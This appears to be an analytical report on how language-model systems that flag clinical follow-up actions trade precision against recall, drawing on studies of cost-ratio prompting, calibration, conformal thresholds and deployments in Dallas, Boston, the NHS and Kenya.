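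GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds, however much the ratio in the prompt changed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. If a hospital asked one of them to treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the model would give misses considerably less weight than that. Giving the models the threshold itself, such as 0.09, instead of the ratio produced similar results.

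With a stated ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold normally adds some false alarms, so the prompt probably also made the model's decisions more consistent. When the definition of emergency also included patients who needed urgent attention but perhaps not a hospital, the model caught roughly 30% more emergencies and made slightly more unnecessary referrals.

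*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of four diagnosis tasks, was less encouraging. Stated costs usually moved models in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Asking a model which cost ratio it uses doesn't help either, because only 24–58% of decisions, depending on the model, matched the ratio it reported for the task in general.

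Liu and colleagues found much worse compliance in four older models that anyone can download, Qwen-2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion). Each model read eight facts, such as age and blood glucose, about each of 768 women and answered HIGH or LOW. The prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in one of three equivalent wordings.

The main test has two parts. HIGH should become more likely when the penalty for a miss rises from 2 to 20 times that for a false alarm, and LOW should become more likely when the penalty for a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that for a miss. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both parts. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed with every other wording.

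In most of the failures, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it applied to. With one wording, the larger Qwen model became less likely to answer HIGH as misses were described as worse. Even telling the models that the two errors were equally bad shifted all four towards LOW, compared with a prompt that didn't mention how bad the errors were.

Even in the two combinations that passed, the answers were in the right order across the cost ratios for only 78% of patients with the larger Llama model and 85% with the larger Qwen model. The test checks only the direction of the change, so a model could pass even if its answers shifted far too little.

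The models had the information they needed but failed to combine it in their answers. Liu and colleagues could read from the models' internal activity both the patient's risk and which error the prompt described as worse. The risk estimates they read this way were about as accurate as those of a conventional statistical model.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Liu's models date from 2024 and had to answer in a single word without reasoning, and Yamin's weaker models also failed when reasoning was off. Capability matters too, since GPT-5.4 complied while using hardly any reasoning. Diabetes risk is also harder to predict from eight facts than an emergency is from a description of symptoms, and only Yamin's prompts told the model to minimise expected cost. Comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of these differences. Only the effect of reasoning has direct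 evidence, which comes from comparisons within Yamin's study.

### From triage to extraction

Triage and diabetes risk assessment both require a prediction about a patient. A system that screens for follow-up actions has to decide whether a text contains a request, usually for many sentences at once. A model that follows a stated ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms in triage may not do so in follow-up screening.

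Studies of extraction show that prompts can change the balance between precision and recall, though not always as intended. In *EPPCMinerBen* (2026), a test on messages between patients and clinicians, Llama-3.3-70B found 90% of the relevant passages with 59% precision when the prompt contained no examples. Adding two examples raised precision to 74% and lowered recall slightly. QwQ, a reasoning model, had about 79% precision but only 55% recall, so reasoning doesn't guarantee higher recall.

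*HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to favour recall. The team had a model score sentences from patient records from 1 to 5 for relevance to a question, and wrote the prompt to strongly encourage including them. Even so, recall was 62%, only four percentage points higher than precision, at 58%.

How documents are grouped can matter more than the instructions. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), GPT-5.4 collected sets of facts from scientific papers with 95% precision and 87% recall when it handled the papers together, but with 61% precision and 73% recall when it handled them one at a time. A hospital that changes the number of sentences per batch could therefore shift its operating point even if the instructions stay the same, and should measure precision and recall again after any such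 change.

### Asking for a probability

A hospital can ask the model how likely each sentence is to contain a follow-up action, then apply the threshold itself instead of relying on the model to weigh the errors. The prompt should not mention how serious each type of error is, because the threshold already accounts for that. If the hospital stores the probabilities, staff can change the threshold or use a different one for each category without running the model again.

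Poor calibration makes it difficult to hold a language model to a chosen threshold. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Judged by their own probabilities, all the models treated missed emergencies as the worse error by default. Poor calibration could explain why a model that does this still misses many emergencies, since its probabilities may be too low.

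They test cut-offs on cases that experts have already reviewed and keep the one with the lowest total of errors, weighted by the ratio clinicians have chosen. As with net benefit, the model must rank cases well, but its probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

Suppose a model overestimates probabilities, so that only 17% of the sentences it scores at 40% contain an action. The right cut-off for a cost ratio of 5 is then 40%, not 17%. If the hospital prefers to put a ratio in the prompt, it should use 1.5, which corresponds to a 40% cut-off.

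The cut-off stays right only while the relationship between the model's scores and the truth is unchanged, so staff would need to recalculate it from time to time. Yamin and colleagues calculated their best cut-offs on the same cases they used to measure performance, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results on new notes.

Stated probabilities are also coarse. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of classification outside medicine, the models' scores took only 11 values. Standard recalibration methods made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4, because the threshold still fell between the same two scores. If the scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the hospital gets the same flags from every threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, which includes the thresholds for cost ratios of 5 and 8.

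Moving the threshold can cause large jumps in recall and false alarms. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of negative cases, GPT-4o's recall fell from 89% to 56%, and its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, far below that limit. Coarse scores are a particular problem at low thresholds. For example, a scale with no values between 0 and 0.1 produces the same flags at a threshold of 2% as at 9%.

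### Token probabilities

Many models can provide a finer score. A language model writes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the answer must be "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as the score. Some suppliers don't release these probabilities.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) tested token probabilities on a task similar to follow-up extraction. GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick listed the body parts and findings in 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had already labelled. Each item's score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which a single low-probability word can lower sharply. Shrestha and Kim then used half of the items to find the cut-off at which no more than 10% of the accepted items were wrong, and tested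 it on the other half.

The two models were about equally accurate before any cut-off, but Llama's scores were more useful for deciding which items to accept. To keep errors to 10% of accepted items, 20% of Llama's items and 59% of GPT-4.1's had to be rejected. If nobody reviewed the rejected items, Llama's recall would fall from 82% to about 67%, and GPT-4.1's from 86% to about 38%. Both models still slightly exceeded the 10% limit on the test half, where 12–13% of accepted items were wrong.

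Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, often giving wrong items a probability near 1. For several categories the cut-off had to be above 0.999. On drug labels, which are more uniform documents, GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident. A hospital therefore can't take a cut-off from one kind of document and use it on another. For findings that the radiologist described as uncertain, such as something the scan "cannot exclude", no cut-off met the limit for either model. Many recommendations for repeat imaging begin with this kind of finding.

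This design limits false flags but not misses. An item that the model never lists has no score, so no cut-off can recover it. To raise recall, a hospital would have to get a score for every sentence, not only those the model lists.

### Repeated runs

Another way to get a score is to run the same prompt several times, with some randomness, and count how often the model flags the sentence. With five runs, a threshold of one flag favours recall and a threshold of five flags favours precision.

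Counting votes across repeated runs of a model helps only where its answers vary between runs. Suppose a model always flags 60% of the real actions, never flags 20%, and flags the other 20% half the time. A single run has a recall of 70%. Flagging anything with at least one vote in five runs raises recall to 79%, and requiring all five votes lowers it to 61%. More runs can't raise recall above 80%, because the model never flags the remaining actions.

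Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, averaged five runs in a system that looks for important sentences missing from AI-written medical summaries. All five runs agreed on 63–90% of sentences, depending on the task. For those sentences, four of the five runs added computation but no information. Agreement also doesn't mean that the answer is right. For example, a model that classifies every past-tense sentence as history will discard the warfarin sentence in all five runs.

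### Combining two models

Two models can disagree where one model always gives the same answer. If a hospital flags a sentence when either model does, it misses an action only when both models miss it. If their errors are independent,

recall (either flags) = 1 − (1 − recall₁) × (1 − recall₂)

recall (both flag) = recall₁ × recall₂

For laboratory actions in the CLIP notes, GPT-5.2 had 74% recall and Gemini 3 Flash had 66%. If their errors were independent, accepting a flag from either model would give a recall of 1 − 0.26 × 0.34 = 91%, and requiring both to flag an action would give 49%. The table compares this with a case in which GPT-5.2 misses 60% of the actions that Gemini misses, a figure invented for the example. It shows false flags per 100 real actions.

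| Rule | Recall, independent errors | Recall, correlated errors | False flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 74% | 74% | 27 |
| Gemini alone | 66% | 66% | 9 |
| Either flags | 91% | 80% | 27–36 |
| Both flag | 49% | 60% | 0–9 |

With correlated errors, adding Gemini to GPT-5.2 finds only 6 more actions instead of 17, for the same extra false flags.

The correlated column is probably closer to the truth, because language models learn from similar text and some sentences are hard for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, nearly every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The tendency was stronger among more accurate models, the ones a hospital would want to combine.

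That result doesn't transfer directly to flags, because two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. For flags, the relevant measure is how often the models are wrong about the same sentence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives better evidence on this: a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, less often than the best single model (91%). If the models had made independent errors and each had usually been right, the majority would almost never have been wrong. But on 98% of the questions, at least one model was right. An "either flags" rule can therefore still increase recall, although with 15 models it would also include the false flags of all 15.

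A person may complement a model better than another model does. In a small trial of CARE, three clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries, sometimes with the software's flags. In the reviews with flags, the software flagged 57% of the omissions and the clinicians highlighted 60% themselves. Together they caught 79%, compared with the 83% expected if their errors were independent. The clinicians could see the flags, so their work wasn't truly independent, but they and the software clearly overlooked different things. Reviews took no longer with the flags than without them.

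### A second model as a checker

A hospital can also use two models in sequence. The first, given a permissive prompt, flags every sentence that might contain an action, and the second removes the false flags. Because the second model checks only this short list, the hospital can perhaps give it more of the note around each sentence.

With 90% recall and 59% precision on patient messages, Llama-3.3-70B would suit the first step. For every 100 relevant passages, it flags 90, along with 63 irrelevant ones. If a checker kept 95% of the true flags and removed 70% of the false ones, the two steps together would have 85% recall and 82% precision.

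The checker can only lower recall, as in the two-stage prompts on the CLIP notes. It can also make the system miss the target that the first step's threshold was set to meet. Bedi and colleagues chose a cut-off for sentence importance so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions would go unflagged. When they added a second filter without adjusting the first, the unflagged share rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the type of document. A hospital should therefore set the threshold on the system's final output.

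### Setting a maximum miss rate

Conformal risk control starts from the share of misses a hospital will accept instead of a cost ratio. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), for example, uses it to put a ceiling on missed findings in diagnosis. For follow-up actions, the hospital would score the sentences in a set of labelled notes and find the highest threshold that satisfies

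(n × average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of labelled notes, and the average miss rate is the share of actions missed in each note, averaged over the notes. The "+ 1" in the numerator treats the next note as if the system will miss every action in it, which protects against a sample where the system happened to miss unusually few. With a limit of 10%, the average miss rate on the labelled notes can be at most 9.1% with 100 notes and 5.5% with 20.

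The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. With a poor score, the system still satisfies the limit but flags many more sentences, and in the extreme case it flags every one.

For omissions, Bedi and colleagues used a stricter version that gives 95% confidence that the true average is within the limit. It needs at least 19 labelled documents for a limit of 15% and, by the same formula, at least 59 for a limit of 5%. The table shows some of their results with a 15% limit.

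| Documents | Sentences that were omissions | Sentences shown for review | Omissions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology reports | 9% | 26% | 90% |
| Clinic conversations | 11% | 29% | 89% |
| Notes on a hospital stay | 49% | 62% | 90% |
| Records behind discharge summaries | 61% | 66% | 91% |

The system stayed within the limit for every type of document. The top two rows are the closest to follow-up extraction, since about 11% of CLIP sentences contain an action. In those rows, reviewers had to read more than a quarter of the text, and only about one in three flagged sentences was a real omission. Thresholds chosen for the best F1 broke the limit in 22 of 30 comparisons, some of which covered flags for invented statements.

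The guarantee limits only the average miss rate across many notes, so individual notes can exceed it. Notes with nothing to find count as having no misses, which lowers the average, especially for rare categories. A hundred CLIP notes contain about 28 imaging actions, so at least 72 of the notes contain none. A system that never flagged imaging would have an average miss rate of at most 28%, and a 15% limit would allow a system to miss about half of all imaging actions. The hospital should apply the imaging limit only to notes that contain an imaging action.

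The guarantee also depends on the labels, which in CARE came from GPT-5. When two clinicians relabelled 15 of the clinic conversations, the average miss rate was 7% by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's. That sample is small, but CLIP's disputed medication labels could cause the same problem.

Most importantly, new notes must resemble the labelled ones used to set the threshold. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a threshold set on easy examples to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37% of harder ones. A threshold set on explicit follow-up requests could similarly miss many implied ones.

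Small samples add further uncertainty. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) calculates that with 50 labelled cases and a 90% target, the true rate has about an 11% chance of being below 85%.

A limit on misses also doesn't account for how many false flags are worth accepting to meet it. In the earlier 1,000-sentence example, a 10% limit would require System A to use a threshold of 0.1. At that threshold, the last 10 actions it finds come with 50 false flags. A hospital that considers a miss three times as bad as a false flag would do better with a threshold of 0.3, even though the system would then miss 20% of the actions.

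## What balance have systems reached on real patient records?

Most systems tested on real patient records have high recall, but their precision depends heavily on how common follow-up is. A language model at Parkland Health in Dallas found about 99% of the radiology reports that called for another scan, and probably 65–80% of its flags were correct. In an NHS medication review, the system flagged every patient who had a problem, but got both the problem and the remedy fully right for only a third of them. In Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors when a language model checked their work, but a randomised trial found no improvement in patients' health. The recall figures are uncertain because they depend on someone carefully reading the records that the system left unflagged.

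### Follow-up scans at Parkland

In 2013, a man in Parkland's emergency department had a chest CT that showed something worrying in his lung, and the radiologist recommended another scan in three months. According to Parkland Health's *2024 Application Summary for John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety and Quality Award* (2024), nobody told his primary care doctor. He came back 18 months later with cancer that had spread widely, and died within two months. In 2018, Parkland's radiologists began marking such reports with a macro, a template phrase that puts the patient on a list for staff to contact. The list was incomplete because radiologists often recommended a scan without using the macro.

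Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes a study, published in NEJM Catalyst in February 2026, of a language model that Parkland built to flag reports that needed follow-up imaging. The researchers used Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, and refined their prompt on 1,000 X-ray, CT, ultrasound and MRI studies. In a random sample of 10,000 reports, the model correctly flagged 513 that needed follow-up imaging, while the macros flagged 83.

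The reported accuracy of 98.7% is not much help, since a system that flagged nothing would be right about 95% of these reports. Precision would be more useful. It isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the other figures. RT Medical's *AI Agent Finds 6x More Cases Than Previous System* gives a recall of 99% for the model and 16% for the macros. If 83 reports are 16% of the total, about 518 reports needed follow-up, and 513 is 99% of 518, which matches the model's recall.

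The same article gives an accuracy of 99% for the model and 58% for the macros. The 58% fits balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, if the macros raised almost no false flags, because (16% + 100%) / 2 = 58%. It can't be ordinary accuracy, because the macros classified roughly 96% of the reports correctly even with 435 misses. If the model's 98.7% is also balanced accuracy, its specificity was about 98.4%, which gives the estimates below.

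| | Follow-up needed | Not needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 513 | about 150 |
| Not flagged | about 5 | about 9,330 |

In that case, precision was about 77%. If the 98.7% is instead ordinary accuracy, there were about 125 false flags and precision was about 80%. Either way, the model found 430 more follow-ups than the macros and raised about one false flag for every three of them. The macros would be better only for someone who considered a false flag about three times as bad as a miss.

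The researchers then ran the model on over 120,000 studies for three months without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 9,600 of them, or 8.0%, compared with about 6.6% in the estimate above. The macros also flagged a slightly larger share than before, so follow-up may have been more common in those months. The model's precision was about 74% if follow-up rose in proportion to the share flagged by the macros, and about 64% if it didn't rise at all.

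### How prevalence changes precision

Parkland Health had tested an earlier version on 1,000 studies, 100 of which had a finding that needed follow-up, and reports a recall of 99.3% and a specificity of 96.7%. A single run with exactly 100 cases can't produce a recall of 99.3%, so the figure may be an average. The next table applies those two rates to four values of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Where the figure comes from | Precision | False flags per 100 true flags |
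| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% | CT and MRI studies at Parkland, earlier estimate | 34% | 192 |
| 5.2% | Parkland's sample of 10,000 reports | 62% | 61 |
| 10% | Parkland's test of 1,000 studies | 77% | 30 |
| 19.9% | Average for radiology reports in an earlier analysis | 88% | 13 |

The first figure comes from HIMSS's *Creating a Large Language Model to Catalog Important Radiologist Recommendations* (2025), the outline of a conference talk. Park, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) cite the last in *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports*. The figures come from different hospitals and reports, and they also use different definitions. The 1.7% covers only findings that need a scan at a later date, while the 19.9% covers follow-up recommendations more broadly. A supplier that tested its system on a sample with plenty of follow-up could report a precision of 77%, but the same software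 could have a precision of 34% where follow-up is rarer.

High precision is even harder to achieve when the target is rarer. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 checked 10,000 real radiology reports for mistakes. Its specificity was good, but mistakes were so rare that only 6% of its alerts were correct.

### From a flag to a completed scan

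Parkland performs over 500,000 imaging studies a year, according to Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging*. If the model flagged 8% of them, staff would receive about 40,000 flags a year. The outreach team handled 827 cases in 2022.

Most flagged patients wouldn't need a phone call. When Parkland examined 601 recommended follow-ups in 2018 and 2019, 42% had happened on time without help, and 17% were overdue with no order. At that rate, about 4,400 of the roughly 26,000 real follow-ups each year would need someone to step in, more than five times as many as the team handled in 2022. Among 256 cases the team recently completed, 11 patients had cancer and 8 needed surgery. The additional cases may be less serious, because radiologists may have used the macro mainly for the findings that worried them most.

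Radiology Business reports that the model led to more scheduled scans. The silent run can't have caused that increase, because staff didn't see the flags. The researchers call for further work on whether flags lead to completed scans or better diagnoses.

To find overdue patients, a hospital also has to know who has already had the scan. Park and colleagues tested software for this task at the University of Washington. They took 586 CT and MRI reports that recommended follow-up for a newly found lesion and collected 5,807 later reports for the same patients. Medical students looked for the first later scan that checked on the lesion and found one in 417 of the 586 cases.

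When software checks whether a patient has had a recommended scan, a false positive means that it accepts the wrong scan as the follow-up and closes the case, so a patient with a growing nodule may never get a reminder. A false negative means that a patient who has already had the scan gets a reminder. High precision is therefore safer for this task, although high recall is safer when the software first looks for recommendations.

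The table shows some of the results. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall, and are per 100 patients who had the right follow-up scan.

| System | Precision | Recall | Needless reminders | Wrong scans accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 91% | 62% | 38 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, selected sentences | 84% | 83% | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, full reports | 74% | 81% | 19 | 28 |
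| Support vector machine (an older method) | 77% | 79% | 21 | 24 |

GPT-4o with selected sentences has the highest F1 of the four, and the fine-tuned Llama has the lowest. But Llama accepts about nine fewer wrong scans, while producing about 20 more needless reminders. Llama is the better choice if wrongly closing a case is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an unnecessary reminder, which is surely true for a possible cancer. However, accepting some of the wrong scans does no harm, because the patient had the right one at another time.

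GPT-4o had higher precision and recall when it received only the sentence with the recommendation, the sentence before it and basic facts such as the type of scan than when it received the full reports. The full reports sometimes led it to accept a later scan of the wrong part of the body as the follow-up, because the two reports used some of the same words.

All the systems would probably score lower in a hospital. The students had excluded reports with very vague recommendations, such as "attention on follow-up is recommended", which a hospital's software would also have to handle.

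### When to repeat a colonoscopy

Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that the CLIP notes come from, was replacing its record system, and many patients would have lost the interval their doctor had chosen for their next colonoscopy and received a standard one instead. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital used GPT-4 Turbo to extract the intervals from old letters and procedure reports and fill in a follow-up date for each patient. The model processed 118,181 records in about nine hours, and the project cost about $12,000.

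On 326 notes labelled by two clinicians, precision was 87.2% (confidence interval 64–92%) and recall was 91.7% (67–92%). These confidence intervals are surprisingly wide, since a recall of 91.7% calculated across all 326 notes together would have one of about 88–94%. The researchers most likely calculated each score separately for every possible follow-up interval (one year, three years and so on) and averaged the results, so that a follow-up interval with one or two patients counted as much as a common one. A recall of 91.7% also matches 11/12, which is what twelve categories would give if the model got eleven completely right and one completely wrong. If so, the model got the follow-up interval wrong for far fewer than 8% of patients.

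In two of the 326 cases, the model invented an interval for a letter that didn't recommend a colonoscopy. One of these letters mentioned a repeat stomach examination in two to three years, a liver ultrasound every six months and a clinic visit in three months. The model scheduled a colonoscopy in three months. At the same rate, the full set of records would contain about 700 invented intervals, but with only two cases, the estimate could be anywhere from 200 to 2,600.

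Hospital staff checked for implausible results, including any interval shorter than six months or longer than ten years. This check would catch the invented three-month colonoscopy interval but not the invented seven-year one. Each entry in the new system also has a comment that includes the name of the source document and a request for the clinician to confirm the interval. An unneeded colonoscopy is more serious than most spurious orders because it requires bowel preparation and usually sedation.

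The realistic alternative to the language model was a set of fixed rules for finding phrases such as "in 3 years". The two methods agreed for 96.1% of 21,172 patients. When they differed by more than six months, the language model was right about 96% of the time. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that the language model avoided significant errors for over 3,000 patients in the full set, more than the highest estimate of the number of intervals it invented.

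### Medication reviews in the NHS

The most detailed study of medication comes from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded GP records of 277 adults. The records listed diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but had no free text. The model had to judge whether each patient's drugs needed changing, which is harder than extracting information from the records.

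A clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed each answer and decided that 206 patients had a problem that needed action. The model had flagged all 206, plus 12 of the 71 patients without a problem, so precision was 94.5% and specificity 83.1%.

A flag was often only partly right, though. The model identified all the problems correctly for 121 of the 206 patients who had any, and it also proposed the right remedy for 71 of those 121, or 34% of the 206. Adding the 59 patients it correctly left alone gives 130 fully correct answers out of 277, or 46.9%. A pharmacist would be right to open the record for 94.5% of the 218 flagged patients, but carrying out the recommendation as written would be fully right for only 71 of them.

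Most of the mistakes were about context rather than facts. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model treated the second tablet as a duplicate and recommended stopping it. A frail 80-year-old had stopped several heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. A clinician judged that if staff followed the faulty recommendations without checking, about 48% of the 178 failures would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, an instruction to stop verapamil (a heart drug) immediately, could have caused severe harm.

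The model also did worse on patients who take many drugs, the group that most needs a review. On a combined score from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

#### Reasoning effort

Normand and colleagues compared three levels of reasoning effort. Another language model scored each problem against the clinician's findings. The last two columns show figures per 100 real problems.

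| Reasoning effort | Precision | Recall | Problems found | False problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 68% | 48% | 48 | 23 |
| Medium | 69% | 57% | 57 | 26 |
| High | 62% | 62% | 62 | 38 |

They describe low effort as favouring precision over recall, but medium effort had slightly higher precision as well as higher recall. Gaining recall lowers precision only between medium and high effort, where each extra problem found comes with about three false ones. The model recognised that something was wrong with 100% of the patients who had a problem, but it found only 57% of the individual problems.

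The comparison may unfairly favour medium effort, because the answer key came from the clinician's review of the model's medium-effort answers. A real problem flagged only at high effort would have counted as a false positive unless the clinician had also identified it.

#### Unstable answers and an anchored reviewer

The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. When the model flagged a patient on the first run, it did so again in 96.4% of later runs, but patients it did not flag at first stayed unflagged in only 62.9% of later runs. At that rate, a typical second run would produce about 22 false flags among the 59 patients the model had correctly left unflagged, compared with 12 false flags in the entire first run.

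Some of those new flags might be correct. The clinician saw the model's answer before making a judgement, so an answer of "no problem" may have discouraged a thorough search, an effect known as anchoring. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect. The clinician's verdicts matched the answers the clinician saw 95.7% of the time, but they calculated that the same verdicts would match a typical repeat run only 87.8% of the time. They treat the gap of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of anchoring.

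Seeing the model's answer before reviewing each record could have anchored the clinician's judgment, which matters most for the perfect recall. The confidence interval of 98.2–100% accounts for chance but not for problems that both the model and the clinician missed. A fairer test would have the clinician review each record before seeing the model's answer. The researchers chose not to do this so that one expert could review more patients in the time available.

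#### Precision in the general population

The 94.5% precision applies to a sample in which 74% of patients had a problem. Normand and colleagues had deliberately chosen many complicated cases. If only 10% of patients had a problem and the error rates stayed the same, a group of 1,000 would include 100 patients with a problem, all flagged, and 900 without one, of whom about 152 would be flagged anyway:

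precision = 100 / (100 + 152) = 40%

The specificity rests on only 71 patients, and its confidence interval gives a precision anywhere from 29% to 53%.

Error rates usually change between populations, however, because the people without a problem differ too, and healthier patients have less that could trigger a false flag. Normand and colleagues estimated performance in the general population from 95 patients who were more typical of it. The model had flagged 51 of them, 46 correctly, so precision was 90.2%. Weighting the results by the share of the population that the model flags gave a prevalence of 41.5% and a specificity of 92.3%. With the original specificity, precision at that prevalence would have been 81%.

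The system may be impractical even at 90% precision, because the model flagged 46% of adults, which would be almost a million people in a region of 2.1 million. The NHS already lacks the staff to meet its targets for medication reviews, so it would need a much higher threshold for flagging patients or a way to rank the flags by severity.

### Blood tests

The figures for laboratory follow-up come from far fewer patients. Normand and colleagues included ten people whose records suggested they were taking methotrexate, which can damage the liver, without the regular liver blood tests it requires. A database search, not the language model, had found them. The clinician agreed that five of the ten needed action. One possible reason for the disagreements is that a hospital specialist was arranging the tests and the results never reached the GP's record. The language model's average score was 0.59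 out of 1 on the methotrexate cases, compared with 0.80 for patients with a stomach ulcer who were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers.

Parkland Health has a programme for patients with an abnormal tumour marker, a blood result that can indicate cancer. Automated reports identify the patients, and nurses check that each one sees a specialist. The share of patients without that follow-up fell from 15% to 11%. Parkland gives no precision or recall figures for the reports. A tumour marker is a number in the laboratory's database, so finding an abnormal one doesn't require a language model.

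### The safety net in Kenya

Penda Health's tool in Nairobi covers tests, diagnoses and prescriptions. As a clinician fills in the record, GPT-4o checks each part and returns green for no concern, yellow for a bell that the clinician can ignore, or red for a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The tool therefore has two thresholds, a low one for a quiet alert and a high one for an interruption.

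Penda set these thresholds with examples in the prompt. Missing vital signs always had to produce a red alert. In early tests, the tool also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but clinicians could not have filled them all without changing how they worked, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Clinicians with the tool initially received at least one red alert in 45% of visits, which fell to 35% by the end as they learned to avoid the errors that caused the alerts. Fewer errors are good for patients, but the precision of the same alerts would tend to fall as real errors became rarer.

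*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

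The tool looked better when language models graded the visits instead of physicians. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% by GPT-4.1's grades, compared with 13% by the physicians'. A hospital that relies on one language model to grade another could overestimate the benefit.

Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. Reviewers judged more than 90% of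 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, so poor precision is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear benefit.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points in favour of the tool to 0.8 against it. Allowing for patients who shared a clinician would widen the interval. Most people who visit these clinics recover anyway, so there are few bad outcomes to prevent. Fourteen days is also too short to detect the benefit of most follow-up scans.

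Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), a team that included Penda staff, report less reassuring results for an earlier version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Of those harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 cases, clinicians fully removed a risk from their first version by the final notes, which is fewer than two patients clearly helped for each harmful recommendation that reached the final notes.

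Penda's quality team had already audited 100 cases from the early months of that version and found no harmful advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the probability of finding none in 100 cases would have been less than one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harmful. A hospital's precision figure could likewise depend on who checks the flags.

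### Estimating recall after launch

Staff have to deal with every false flag, so they will probably notice if precision falls. Recall can fall unnoticed for months, for instance after radiologists change how they word their reports, because most misses stay in records that nobody reads.

The remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged records, estimate how many misses the rest contain, and calculate

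recall = true flags / (true flags + estimated misses)

In the NHS population estimate, the model would flag 463 of every 1,000 adults, about 418 of them correctly, and leave 537 unflagged. The clinician reviewed 44 unflagged patients and found no misses, which gives an estimated recall of 100%. But with no misses in n records, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 / 44, or 6.8%, which would mean 37 missed patients among the 537. Recall could therefore be as low as 418 / (418 + 37), or 92%, even before allowing for anchoring.

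Checking recall for follow-up scans takes a larger sample because misses are rarer. In Parkland's silent run, the model flagged 9,600 studies and left about 110,400 unflagged. If 70% of the flags were correct, 6,720 were true flags, and recall of at least 90% would allow at most 747 misses, or 0.68% of the unflagged studies. To support that recall, a reviewer would have to read about 440 unflagged reports (3 / 0.0068) without finding a miss. The table repeats the calculation for higher recall targets.

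| Recall to confirm | Most misses allowed | Share of unflagged reports | Reports to read, if none is a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 747 | 0.68% | 440 |
| 95% | 354 | 0.32% | 940 |
| 99% | 68 | 0.06% | 4,900 |

At a minute per report, confirming that recall is above 90% takes about seven hours, which is realistic for most hospitals. Confirming Parkland's 99% after launch would take about 80 hours, which is the scale of a research project.

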